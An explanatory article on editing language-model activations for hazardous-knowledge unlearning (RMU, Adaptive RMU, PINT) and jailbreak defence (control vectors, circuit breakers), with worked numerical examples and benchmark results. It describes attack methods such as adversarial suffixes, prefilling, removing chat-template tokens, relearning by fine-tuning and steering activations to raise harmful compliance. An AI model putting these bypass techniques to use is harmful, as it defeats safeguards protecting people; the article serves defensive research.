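# Editing internal representations for unlearning and jailbreak defence in language models

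## What is a model's internal representation, and how can one intervene on it?

A large language model produces text by turning its input into long lists of numbers, transforming those lists many times, and using the last of them to predict the next piece of text. The lists in between are the model's internal representations, or activations. In most safety training, developers reward or penalise the model's output and leave the training process to find the internal changes that improve it. Since 2023, researchers have developed methods that target the activations directly, either to suppress hazardous knowledge or to interrupt a harmful answer while the model is producing it.

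The usual approach, refusal training, shows a model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards refusals over compliance, until the model declines such requests by default. Jailbreaks, prompts that get the trained model to comply anyway, are evidence that it mostly keeps the ability to comply. A string of nonsense characters cannot teach a model how to make a toxin, so if the model gives a correct recipe after such a string, it could already produce one.

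The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested, although some had come to take more expert time to jailbreak (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, December 2025). By July 2026, the estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both jailbroken. The ranking rates each model's safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the resistance comes from refusal training.

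### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. A stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, then updates these vectors. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a token's vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the "residual stream".

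Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector for "it" can come to reflect the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP module (for multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. If h(l) is the vector for some token after layer l, a(l) the attention output and m(l) the MLP output, then

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l).

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. "Representation" and "activation" both mean the vector for one token at one layer. This vector has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

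Whatever one layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues point out, so a change made at a single layer reaches all the layers after it. They also note that rotating the whole space, and the model's matrices to match, would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. No single coordinate of the stream is therefore guaranteed to have a meaning of its own, so researchers look for meaning in directions, each of which may involve all the coordinates.

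MLP modules get special attention because they seem to store much factual knowledge. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) writes such a module as f(x·Kᵀ)·V. The module compares the input vector x with each row of a matrix K (the keys), applies a simple non-linear function f to the scores, and uses the results to weight the rows of a second matrix V (the values). When x matches a key, the module adds the corresponding value to the residual stream.

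Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for this kind of recall in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran the model on factual prompts, such as one about the city where the Space Needle stands, and then again with noise added to the subject's name. Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought the answer back. Restoring MLP output in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention output at the same token. They could also insert a new fact by rewriting one MLP matrix.

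*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) counts such probing and editing studies as strong evidence that MLPs are a place where models store facts. But Meng's experiments involve simple facts that link a subject to an object. They don't establish that a different sort of knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot a failed laboratory protocol, is stored in the same place.

### Length, angle and distance

Describing how much training has changed an activation requires a measure. Take a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3). The norm of a vector is its length, which is √(3² + 4²) = 5 for a and also 5 for b. The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, which gives 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 for a and b. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both norms, here 24/(5×5) = 0.96. It depends only on the angle between the vectors, and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions).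 The vector c = (−4, 3) has a dot product of −12 + 12 = 0 with a, so the two are orthogonal, and moving along c does not change one's position along a.

Two vectors can point in the same direction and still be far apart. Doubling a, for example, gives (6, 8), which has a cosine similarity of 1 with a but lies 5 units away from it. This counts as a large change in a training loss based on distance, but as no change in one based on cosine similarity. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method for suppressing hazardous knowledge, uses distance, while the main form of circuit breaker, a method for disrupting harmful answers through training, uses cosine similarity.

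Unlike in two dimensions, almost any two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Their cosine similarity typically differs from zero by only about 1/√4096, or 0.016. This leaves room for a great many concepts that barely overlap. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) lists the superposition hypothesis among the theoretical foundations of the field. The hypothesis is that networks use these nearly orthogonal directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. If so, an intervention on one feature may disturb others.

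### Reading a concept from activations

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) gave scattered work of this kind a name and a common method. They define representation engineering (RepE) as using representations, rather than neurons or the circuits connecting them, as the basic unit for understanding and controlling high-level concepts such as honesty. Their techniques do not depend on their broader argument for working at that level. The techniques are representation reading, which detects a concept in the activations without changing them, and representation control, which changes the activations to change behaviour.

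Reading a representation starts with contrasting prompts. To find a direction for honesty, researchers run the same statement through the model twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest, and record the activation at the same layer and token each time. The two prompts share their topic and most of their wording, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what is unrelated to honesty.

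Suppose activations had two coordinates. For one statement, the honest prompt gives (4, 1) and the dishonest prompt gives (1, 2), a difference of (3, −1). For a statement on another topic, the prompts give (5, 4) and (2, 3), a difference of (3, 1). The average difference is v = (3, 0), because the differences in the second coordinate, which varied with the topic, cancel. We can read a new activation by taking its dot product with (1, 0), the unit vector along v, which gives its first coordinate. The honest examples average 4.5 on this coordinate and the dishonest ones 1.5, so the midpoint, 3, is a natural threshold. A new activation of (4, 7) is classified as honest because 4 is above 3.

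Zou and colleagues mostly used a variant of this. They flipped the sign of every other difference and took the first principal component, the direction along which the resulting vectors vary most. Without the flips, the differences in the example, (3, −1) and (3, 1), vary only in the second coordinate, so their first principal component is the topic. Flipping one gives (3, −1) and (−3, −1), which vary only in the first coordinate. Zou and colleagues report that 5 to 128 examples were typically enough. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, found seven papers that compared such calculations, and the simple average, or difference in means, performed best in six of them. Another option is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled activations, whose weights can serve as a direction.

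Harmfulness is the concept most relevant to jailbreaks. Zou and colleagues used 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions to extract a direction from the activations of Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. This direction distinguished held-out harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they added an adversarial suffix, a string of apparent gibberish found by automated search, which got past the model's refusals in the vast majority of cases. The suffix therefore did not make harmful requests look harmless in the activations. However, the harmful and benign instructions came from different collections, so the direction may partly reflect a difference in style.

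*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Chat models wrap each request in a template, a fixed set of tokens that marks where the user's text ends. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, activations at the last token of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the last token of the template clustered by whether the model then refused. Removing the template's closing tokens cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B, and by less in the other two models.

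A further experiment showed that the two directions have different causal effects. The researchers took harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and appended a question about whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction shifted the model's answer towards yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction still produced a "No". The researchers also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, and that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions leaves the harmfulness signal almost unchanged. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation in five model families and finds it widest in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The idea that jailbreaks exploit this separation is still a hypothesis in that paper.

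### Changing activations at run time or by training

The simplest form of control reuses the direction v found by reading. While the model runs, we add a multiple of v to the activation h at one or more layers, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. A direction used this way is called a control vector. With v = (3, 0) and α = 1, the activation (1.5, 6) from a dishonest answer becomes (4.5, 6), which is in the middle of the honest range. Subtracting v has the opposite effect. We can also remove a concept by projection, which subtracts the part of h that lies along v, giving h′ = h − (h·v/‖v‖²)v. This turns (4, 7) into (0, 7).

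Pushing every input towards "harmful" with the same vector v makes the model refuse more attacks, but also more innocent requests, a failure known as over-refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore also tried a piecewise rule, which adds v where the activation already leans towards "harmful" and subtracts v where the activation leans the other way. They compared the two methods on Vicuna-13B, using 500 unseen instructions, half of them harmful.

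| Control | Harmless requests followed (plain prompt) | Harmful requests refused (plain prompt) | Refused under a hand-written jailbreak | Refused under an adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 99% | 65% | 16% |
| Same vector for every input | 86% | 99% | 78% | 81% |
| Piece-wise rule | 88% | 99% | 84% | 83% |

The gain against the suffix is large, from 16% to 83%, but helpfulness on ordinary prompts fell by six points. Nobody in this experiment designed an attack to defeat the control.

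Changing a model's representations at run time requires extra components whenever the model is in use. Zou and colleagues proposed Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA), which trains the change into the weights instead.

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model, and attach small trainable matrices, known as low-rank adapters, to a second copy.
2. Run the frozen copy on an example with the positive instruction and again with the negative one, and subtract to get a difference vector for that example.
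3. Run the frozen copy on the same example with a neutral prompt, and add a multiple of the difference vector to its activation. The sum is the target.
4. Run the adapted copy on the neutral prompt. The loss is the distance between its activation and the target, counted only over the tokens of the response.
5. Adjust the adapters to reduce the loss, and repeat over many examples.

If the frozen activation is (1.5, 6), the target is (4.5, 6) and the adapted model currently gives (2.5, 6), the loss is 2. Ordinary fine-tuning computes its loss from next-word probabilities. Here the words of the response are used only to produce activations, and no term of the loss rewards or penalises a particular output.

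On TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite common misconceptions, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 35.9%. Adding a fixed honesty vector raised the score to 42.4%, and LoRRA raised it to 47.5%. Computing a new difference vector for every input gave the highest score, 54.0%, but took more than three times the computation at run time.

The loss on activations in RMU and circuit breakers comes from this line of work, but neither method uses a concept vector. Wehner and colleagues classify such methods separately, as training that disrupts activations on unwanted text without first finding a direction for any concept.

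A direction that accurately detects a concept may still have little effect on the model's output when it is added or suppressed. Zou and colleagues compared ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how good or bad a described situation is. Logistic regression, a standard kind of probe, classified situations most accurately, yet adding or suppressing its direction hardly changed what the model wrote. It had found something that correlates with the concept but that the model makes little use of. These methods also assume that concepts are represented linearly, as directions. Bartoszcze and colleagues find much better support for the weak version of this assumption, that some features are linear, than for the strong version, that all of them are. A result for honesty or harmfulness therefore does not automatically carry over to, say, knowledge of virology.

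### Unlearning, and the attackers it has to face

Machine unlearning began as a data protection problem. The goal was to take a trained model and produce the one that would have resulted from training without certain records. The goal is looser for hazardous knowledge. Developers want the model to lose an ability, such as answering expert questions on enhancing pathogens, regardless of which documents the ability came from.

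In practice, researchers use two collections of text. The forget set contains material whose processing they want to disrupt, such as papers on dangerous biology, and the retain set contains material whose processing should stay the same. Training minimises a weighted sum of two terms, one that pushes the model away from its old behaviour on the forget set and one that penalises any change on the retain set. Too little weight on the retain term damages the model generally, while too much leaves the hazardous knowledge in place. The choice of retain texts also matters. Ordinary and dangerous biology share most of their vocabulary, so a retain set of encyclopaedia articles on unrelated subjects does little to train the model to distinguish them.

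Whether any of this counts as a success depends on what the attacker can do. Two cases recur in the experiments.

A prompt-only user reaches the model through a chat window or a programming interface and controls only the input text. They can rephrase a request, role-play, spread the request over several turns, or paste in a suffix that someone else found. The suffix that Zou and colleagues used against Vicuna was not specific to that model, so an attacker can search for a suffix on an open model and try it on a closed one. Researchers often test defences against a stronger attacker, such as one who can compute gradients through the defended model while searching for an input, because a defence that survives this attacker should also survive a prompt-only user.

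Someone who holds the weights can do everything a prompt-only user can, and can also alter the model. This includes anyone who downloads an open-weight model or steals a closed one. Such an attacker may be able to recover suppressed knowledge by fine-tuning the model on a modest amount of text, which researchers call a relearning attack. They can also use the tools of representation control. When Zou and colleagues added a vector for happiness to the activations of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 100%. A method can hold up well against prompts and offer almost no protection against an attacker with the weights, so calling a model "robust" means little without specifying which kind of attacker it is robust against.

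### Four benchmarks

WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, chosen to track hazardous knowledge while being harmless enough to publish. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and a score near that after unlearning is the usual sign of success. This sign is indirect because a model can fail a multiple-choice test and still hold the knowledge in a form that other prompts or further training would bring out.

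MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has the same four-option format and covers 57 subjects, from law to college physics. Researchers in this area use it mainly to detect collateral damage, by comparing the same model's scores before and after the intervention. MT-Bench poses 80 open-ended, two-turn questions, and a strong language model grades the replies from 1 to 10. It can therefore detect damage that multiple-choice tests miss, such as when a model still knows the answers but no longer writes coherent ones.

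HarmBench provides harmful requests, a range of automated attacks and a classifier that labels whether a response carries out the request. It measures the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests the model complies with under a given attack. A lower ASR is better for the defender, but the rate depends on the attack as much as on the model, so results from two papers are comparable only if both used the same attacks and requests.

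## Why does pushing activations to a random target stop a model from answering?

RMU trains a model until its activations on forget texts, at one chosen layer, lie close to a vector cu. The direction u is random and the coefficient c sets the vector's length, so the target has nothing to do with viruses or malware. The forget loss is the squared distance between an activation and this target. A weighted retain term adds the squared distance between the trained model's activations on retain texts and those of a frozen copy of the original model. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. Its accuracy fell from 63.7% to 28.8% on WMDP's biology questions and from 43.5% to 28.8% on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing scores about 25%. Its MMLU score fell by only 1.3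 points.

The forget and retain texts determine which subjects the training affects, but this doesn't explain why pushing activations towards a random target makes the model unable to answer.

### One activation for every question

Dang and colleagues start from an idealised model in which the training has fully succeeded. At the chosen layer, every token of a forget text then has the activation cu + ε, where ε is a small random error. The later layers together compute some function g of this activation, and a final matrix W turns the result into logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. For small errors,

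logits ≈ W g(cu) + W J ε,

where J contains the derivatives of g at cu, which measure how strongly small changes in the activation affect the output of the later layers.

The first term is the same for every forget text. A question about how to culture a virus and a question about how to disperse one produce the same scores on average, differing only by noise. The later layers may work as they did before, but they no longer receive the information needed to tell the two questions apart.

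Dang and colleagues also argue that the model becomes less confident in its next token, and that a larger c could make its output more random. The mathematics doesn't establish this, because one step relies on the variance of cu growing with c². That variance is across different random draws of u, but RMU draws u once and keeps it. A constant activation could in principle make the later layers assign very high probability to one wrong token. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that these layers are too non-linear to analyse completely, and turn to measurement.

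In one experiment, Zephyr-7B generated 30 tokens for each of 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, both before and after RMU. After RMU, the highest logits at each token clustered more tightly and peaked at a lower value. This is consistent with lower confidence, although the highest logit is an imperfect measure of confidence because adding the same amount to every logit changes it without changing the probabilities.

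The same analysis may explain why RMU models resist automated searches for adversarial suffixes. These searches use gradients to estimate which token substitutions would make a harmful answer more likely. If the activation stays near cu whatever the tokens are, the gradient is close to zero and can't guide the search. But a suffix that works could still exist, and an attacker might find it by a method that doesn't use gradients. Dang and colleagues leave black-box attacks (those without access to the model's internals) to future work.

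If the later layers fail because of the activation they receive, changing that activation should have the same effect without changing any weights. Gated activation redirection, a method from May 2026, redirects activations while the model is running. It lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, and on MMLU from 58.90% to 58.05%. The method doesn't change the weights, so they must still contain whatever the model knew about cybersecurity, and anyone who has them can run the model without the redirection.

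### How long the target has to be

In the 2024 experiments, raising c in RMU made WMDP accuracy fall faster and further. It also aligned the forget activations more closely with u, until most had a cosine similarity near 1. But MMLU accuracy fell substantially at the larger values too, so developers have to choose a c that disrupts the forget texts without doing too much damage elsewhere.

The right value of c also depends on the layer. Dang and colleagues fixed it at 6.5 and applied RMU to Zephyr-7B at each layer from 3 to 31. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and was ineffective from layer 11 onwards. In the early layers, activations on forget texts start with norms below 6.5 and grow towards that value during training. In the middle and later layers, their norms start above 6.5 and hardly change, and the forget loss does not converge.

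Squared distance alone can't explain this asymmetry, since its gradient pulls a long vector inwards just as it pushes a short one outwards. The training set-up may have contributed, because it updated the weights of only three layers for 500 steps and gave the retain term a weight of 1,200. Shortening the later activations may therefore have added too large a penalty on retain texts. The experiments do not separate these possibilities.

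Another reason to expect later layers to need a longer target is that the paper found them less sensitive to noise in Zephyr-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B. Adding a fixed amount of noise to an activation caused a smaller relative change in the output of the following layers when the activation was in a deeper layer. A displacement that disrupts the computation in an early layer may therefore have little effect in a late one.

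Both observations suggest setting the length of the target relative to the original activation. If h₀(x) is the activation of the frozen model on a forget text x, Adaptive RMU replaces the fixed target cu with

β‖h₀(x)‖u,

where β is a scaling factor, set to 5 in the main experiments. An activation of length 2 then gets a target of length 10, and one of length 30 gets a target of length 150. As long as β is greater than 1, the target is longer than the original activation at every layer. The retain term stays the same. Training can calculate each norm once and store it, so the method adds almost no computation, and developers no longer have to search for a separate c at each layer. They do still have to choose β by trial and error.

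At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU lowered accuracy to 23.7% in biology and 26.5% in cybersecurity, which is 5.1 and 2.3 points below ordinary RMU. Its MMLU accuracy was also 1.8 points lower. Both methods brought biology and cybersecurity accuracy close to the level expected from guessing, so there was little left to gain at this layer. Adaptive RMU is more useful where ordinary RMU fails. Across layers 11 to 31, it reduced average accuracy by a further 15.6% in biology and 9.6% in cybersecurity.

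However, the adaptive target doesn't work at every layer. Llama 3 8B scored 71.2% in biology before unlearning, and its accuracy fell below 40% at only 8 of the 29 layers tested. It was still 65.1% at layer 10 and about 70% at several of the last layers. Yi-6B, another open model, scored 26.1% after unlearning at layer 7, 63.3% at layer 8 and 26.2% at layer 9. The length of the target can't fully explain such a jump between neighbouring layers.

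### Forget-set words in harmless questions

A model that sends forget texts to a common point has to recognise them, and individual words are an easy cue. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when such a word appears in an unrelated question. They replaced one wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set that accompanies the WMDP questions. An anatomy question about a compressed facial nerve, for instance, then had the name of a virus as one of its four options.

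The new option is obviously wrong, so if anything it should make a question easier. The original Zephyr-7B improved slightly, from 58.4% to 59.8%, but the RMU model dropped from 56.8% to 47.3%, even though nobody was attacking it and the questions had nothing to do with hazardous biology.

Dang and colleagues explain this by comparing RMU to a backdoor attack, in which someone poisons training data so that a trigger in the input produces a behaviour the attacker chose. RMU pairs the tokens of the forget set with the target cu, which accidentally turns them into triggers. A single trigger in a harmless question can then shift the activations away from those the model needs to answer. On this account, RMU leaves the knowledge in place and changes how the model behaves when the trigger appears.

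Dang and colleagues model the shift as small random noise in the activation. The output then also changes randomly, with a variance that grows with the size of the shift. This suggests that a longer target should make the model more fragile, and accuracy on the altered questions did fall as they raised c in RMU or β in Adaptive RMU. Longer targets help at deeper layers, but they lower accuracy on altered questions, which the ordinary MMLU score does not measure, so Dang and colleagues recommend intervening at earlier layers.

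The proposed remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, changes the retain term. Ordinary RMU compares the trained model's activation on a retain text with the frozen model's. The new method first adds a small random vector, drawn afresh each time, to the frozen model's activation. This is meant to make the model less sensitive to small disturbances, including those that forget-set words cause.

How the noise helps is less clear. The noisy targets average out to the original ones over many draws, so the retain loss has its minimum in the same place. Any benefit for RMU must come from how the noise affects individual training steps. The paper suggests that the noise blurs the boundary around forget-set words and leads training to solutions where small changes in activations matter less.

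The table gives results for Zephyr-7B. It includes negative preference optimisation (NPO), an output-based method that lowers the probability the model assigns to the forget texts. WMDP here covers biology and cybersecurity. The last column shows accuracy on the altered MMLU questions after training with noise.

| Method | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with a forget-set word | The same, after noise training |
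|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4% | 58.4% | 59.8% | – |
| RMU | 28.2% | 56.8% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 56.6% |
| NPO | 27.2% | 55.8% | 29.4% | 48.0% |

On the altered questions, noise training recovered 5 of the 12.5 points separating the RMU model from the original. This is a modest advantage over weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of discouraging overfitting, which recovered 2 to 2.5 points. The advantage was larger for Adaptive RMU, where noise training recovered 13.3 points while weight decay and dropout made the model worse. For the methods in the table, noise training changed ordinary MMLU accuracy very little and raised WMDP accuracy by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

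The theoretical guarantee that Dang and colleagues claim for the method is weak. They derive an approximate probability that noise training cancels the harm from a forget-set word, and it never exceeds one half. As they increased the noise, accuracy on the altered questions rose at first, then declined. The models trained with noise also seemed to relearn the suppressed knowledge faster, so greater reliability for ordinary users may mean less protection against someone who can retrain the model.

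NPO's result in the table shows that output-based methods can have this problem too. Dang and colleagues argue that output-based and activation-based methods do much the same thing. If an activation already gives a low loss on a forget text, adding small random noise to it raises the loss on average, by an amount that depends on how sharply the loss curves around that point. Output-based methods raise the loss on forget texts directly. However, the argument assumes that the noise is small and centred on zero, while RMU may move an activation a long way in one fixed direction, so the resemblance is plausible but the methods haven't been shown to be equivalent.

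### Independence without collapse

The form of the RMU loss gives a clearer reason why a meaningless target can work. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) points out that the average squared distance from a set of activations to a target equals the squared distance from the average activation to the target plus the spread of the activations around their average.

If two forget activations are (1, 5) and (3, 1) and the target is (6, 3), their squared distances from the target are 29 and 13, which average 21. The average activation is (2, 3). Its squared distance from the target is 16, and each activation's squared distance from it is 5. These add up to the average squared distance from the target, 16 + 5 = 21.

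Reducing the first part to zero moves the group of activations to the target, while eliminating the second makes the activations identical across texts. The later layers then lack the information they need to answer one question differently from another. Any target would have this effect if all the activations reached it. Real training leaves some spread, which may be why the target's length still matters so much in practice.

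Collapsing all the activations to one point is sufficient for forgetting, but not necessary. A model can only reproduce a forgotten text if its activations carry information about the next token, so they can still vary in ways that don't carry this information. Shkabrii and colleagues therefore propose PINT (Prefix-representation Independence of the Next Token), which trains the final-layer activations on forget texts to be statistically independent of the tokens that follow.

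One example concerns a fictional author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If RMU sends all the relevant activations to the same point, the later layers have no basis for giving the two parents different occupations. Under PINT, the model can still give different answers, as long as they don't depend on the true ones. In one test, it made the father an actor and the mother a professor of literature.

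To measure dependence, PINT uses the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). For a batch of forget texts, training proceeds as follows.

1. Take the final-layer activation at each position and the token that actually comes next.
2. For every pair of positions, calculate how close the two activations are and note whether the next tokens are identical.
3. Calculate HSIC from these comparisons. It is high when positions with the same next token tend to have similar activations.
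4. Adjust the weights to lower HSIC, while a retain term like RMU's keeps the final-layer activations on retain texts close to those of the original model.

With the comparison functions PINT uses, HSIC is zero only when activations and next tokens are independent, so it can detect non-linear relationships that ordinary correlation would miss.

Shkabrii and colleagues also prove a bound on exact memorisation, the share of positions in the forget set where the model's top prediction is the true next token. A model can predict some tokens correctly without remembering the text, because words such as "was" and "a" are common everywhere. The researchers therefore subtract a baseline, the rate at which the model's predictions would match tokens drawn at random from the forget set. This is about 1% on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. The remainder is at most the square root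 of HSIC times a factor that depends on the model, so if HSIC is zero, the model can predict the forgotten tokens no better than the baseline.

The factor matters when HSIC is small but not zero. It is low when nearby activations lead to the same prediction, but it can grow during training, which would weaken the bound. The researchers calculated the factor for models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that the bound as a whole was below its starting value at every checkpoint they examined. The bound applies to next-token predictions on the forget texts, so it does not directly cover rephrased questions or models that are trained further.

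A second result is that when both losses use the same final-layer activations, a small RMU loss guarantees a small HSIC. The reverse does not hold, because activations can be spread widely and still carry no information about the next token.

To test whether this difference matters in practice, the researchers invented 1,024 people, each with one of eight occupations and one of eight university majors, assigned so that neither could be inferred from the other. They taught these facts to a 1-billion-parameter model, then tried to make it forget the occupations of 256 people while keeping their majors. Both methods brought accuracy on occupations close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. Accuracy on majors stayed at 97% under PINT but fell from 99% to 19% under RMU, even after they tuned RMU's layer and other settings.

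This test isolates the weakness well, but it is hard for RMU by design because it uses two facts about the same person and one-token answers. The gap was smaller across a wider set of benchmarks. Shkabrii and colleagues tried about 2,400 settings in total and scored each method by how much general performance it kept at different levels of forgetting, with 1 as the best possible score. PINT averaged 0.95, and none of the six other methods, including RMU, averaged more than 0.90. On Llama 3 70B, PINT lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6% and on MMLU by only 0.2 points, but the researchers did not report RMU results for that model.

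### Neighbouring subjects

The same weakness appears when ordinary school and university subjects are removed. Dang and colleagues (2024) used Adaptive RMU to remove economics, law and physics from Zephyr-7B, with general Wikipedia text as the retain set. At layer 7, accuracy fell from 58.0% to 27.0% in economics, from 55.6% to 26.4% in law and from 38.5% to 23.8% in physics. Accuracy on the remaining MMLU subjects also fell, from 58.9% to 39.4%. Removing hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge with the same method had lowered accuracy across MMLU by only about 3 points.

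Some of the damage may come from using such general retain texts, but a retain set closer to the unlearned subjects doesn't necessarily prevent it. When the researchers replaced Wikipedia with WMDP's own retain sets, which contain general biology papers and ordinary computing material, unlearning almost stopped working. At layer 7, biology accuracy fell only from 63.7% to 62.6%. At the only two layers where both WMDP scores came close to chance, MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to about 30%.

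Shared vocabulary is a likely cause. The average overlap in single words between the forget and retain sets was 20.8% for biology and 27.5% for cybersecurity. When a word appears in both sets, the forget term pushes its activation towards the random target while the retain term pulls it back towards its original value.

A random target cannot avoid this conflict because it moves the whole activation, including the parts shared with harmless subjects. Feature-selective misdirection, proposed in December 2025, changes only selected features of the activation. This requires identifying the features that carry hazardous knowledge, a step RMU avoids by using a random target.

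## How do circuit breakers stop a harmful answer?

RMU suppresses knowledge of a subject, such as dangerous biology. Jailbreaks can also draw out threats, scams and disinformation, which rely mostly on ordinary knowledge that a developer would want the model to keep. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) therefore used a similar kind of training to change a model's activations while it writes a harmful answer, so that the answer turns into nonsense. In their own tests, this cut Llama 3 8B's compliance with harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over plain requests and nine attacks.

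### Many prompts, fewer kinds of answer

An attacker can ask for bomb-making instructions through role-play, in another language or with a string of gibberish attached. Refusal training is meant to cover this variety, as is adversarial training, which adds known attacks to the training data, but a new attack may fall outside both. Every successful attack ends with the model writing the instructions. If its activations at that stage are much the same whichever prompt came first, a developer can disrupt them without having seen the prompt. The training data then has to cover the answers a model should never give, which Zou and colleagues regard as a better-defined set than the prompts that might elicit them.

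The defender also benefits because a model writes one token at a time. A refusal-trained model is often less likely to refuse once it has begun to comply. The prefilling attack exploits this by supplying the first words of the answer, such as "Sure, here is how to", and letting the model continue. A defence that can act at any token has more chances to stop the answer after those words.

Zou and colleagues go further and call the representation behind a harmful output "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". This can't be literally true, because attention carries information from the prompt into the vectors of all later tokens, so a jailbreak leaves some trace in them. The method only needs the activations during an attack to be close enough to those in training for the trained change to carry over.

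Circuit-breaker training alters the model's weights so that harmful text produces different activations during the model's normal computation. Despite the name, no separate device monitors the model and shuts it off when something goes wrong. The method also doesn't require finding a circuit, in the sense of a specific set of connected components that produces a behaviour.

Training changes only low-rank adapters, as in LoRRA. Each adapter consists of two thin matrices, A and B, and the layer multiplies its input by W + BA instead of its original weight matrix W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, A and B together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. After training, developers can add BA to W, so the model stays the same size and speed. Zou and colleagues chose adapters because training was more stable and the model kept more of its ordinary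 abilities than when they adjusted the weights directly.

### Representation Rerouting line by line

The main circuit-breaker method, Representation Rerouting (RR), uses a frozen copy of the original model and a second copy with trainable adapters. It trains on a retain set and a circuit breaker set of harmful text, which takes the place of RMU's forget set. Each training step t, out of T in total, proceeds as follows.

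1. Draw a batch of examples from each set.
2. Set two coefficients, c_s = α(1 − t/2T) for the harmful text and c_r = αt/2T for the retained text.
3. Run both models on the harmful text. If h is the frozen model's activation and h′ the trained model's, compute L_s = ReLU(cos(h, h′)), where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero.
4. Run both models on the retained text and compute the distance between their activations, L_r = ‖h − h′‖.
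5. Add the two losses with their coefficients, L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r, and adjust the adapters to reduce the total.

Suppose a token's original activation is h = (3, 4). Before training, h′ is also (3, 4), so the cosine similarity and the loss are both 1. If training moves h′ to (5, 0), the dot product is 15 and both norms are 5, so the loss falls to 15/25 = 0.6. If h′ reaches (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the new activation is orthogonal to the old one and the loss is 0.

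Lengthening an activation without turning it does not reduce the loss, and neither does turning it past a right angle. At (−3, −4), the exact opposite of the original (3, 4), the cosine similarity is −1, which ReLU converts to 0. Without ReLU, training would keep moving the activation towards this opposite, which is as closely related to the original as a copy would be. Only two directions are orthogonal to (3, 4) in two dimensions, but a space of 4,096 dimensions has 4,095 independent ones, so training can move the activation in many different directions.

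The retain loss is stricter because it penalises a change in either the direction or the length of a harmless text's activations. If (3, 4) came from a harmless conversation and training moved it to (4, −3), the penalty would be √(1² + 7²), or about 7.1.

During training, the coefficients shift weight from disruption to preservation. For Llama 3 8B, Zou and colleagues set α to 10 and T to 150. The harmful-text loss starts with a weight of almost 10 and the retain loss with almost none. Halfway through, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the last step both are 5. A retain penalty would have little effect at the very start, because fresh adapters leave the activations unchanged, but it becomes useful once the harmful-text loss has begun to change them.

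The two terms can influence training unequally even when their weights are equal at the end, because L_s cannot exceed 1, while L_r has no upper limit and grows with the length of the activations. The constant α multiplies both terms, so it scales the total loss without changing the balance between them, which the schedule sets.

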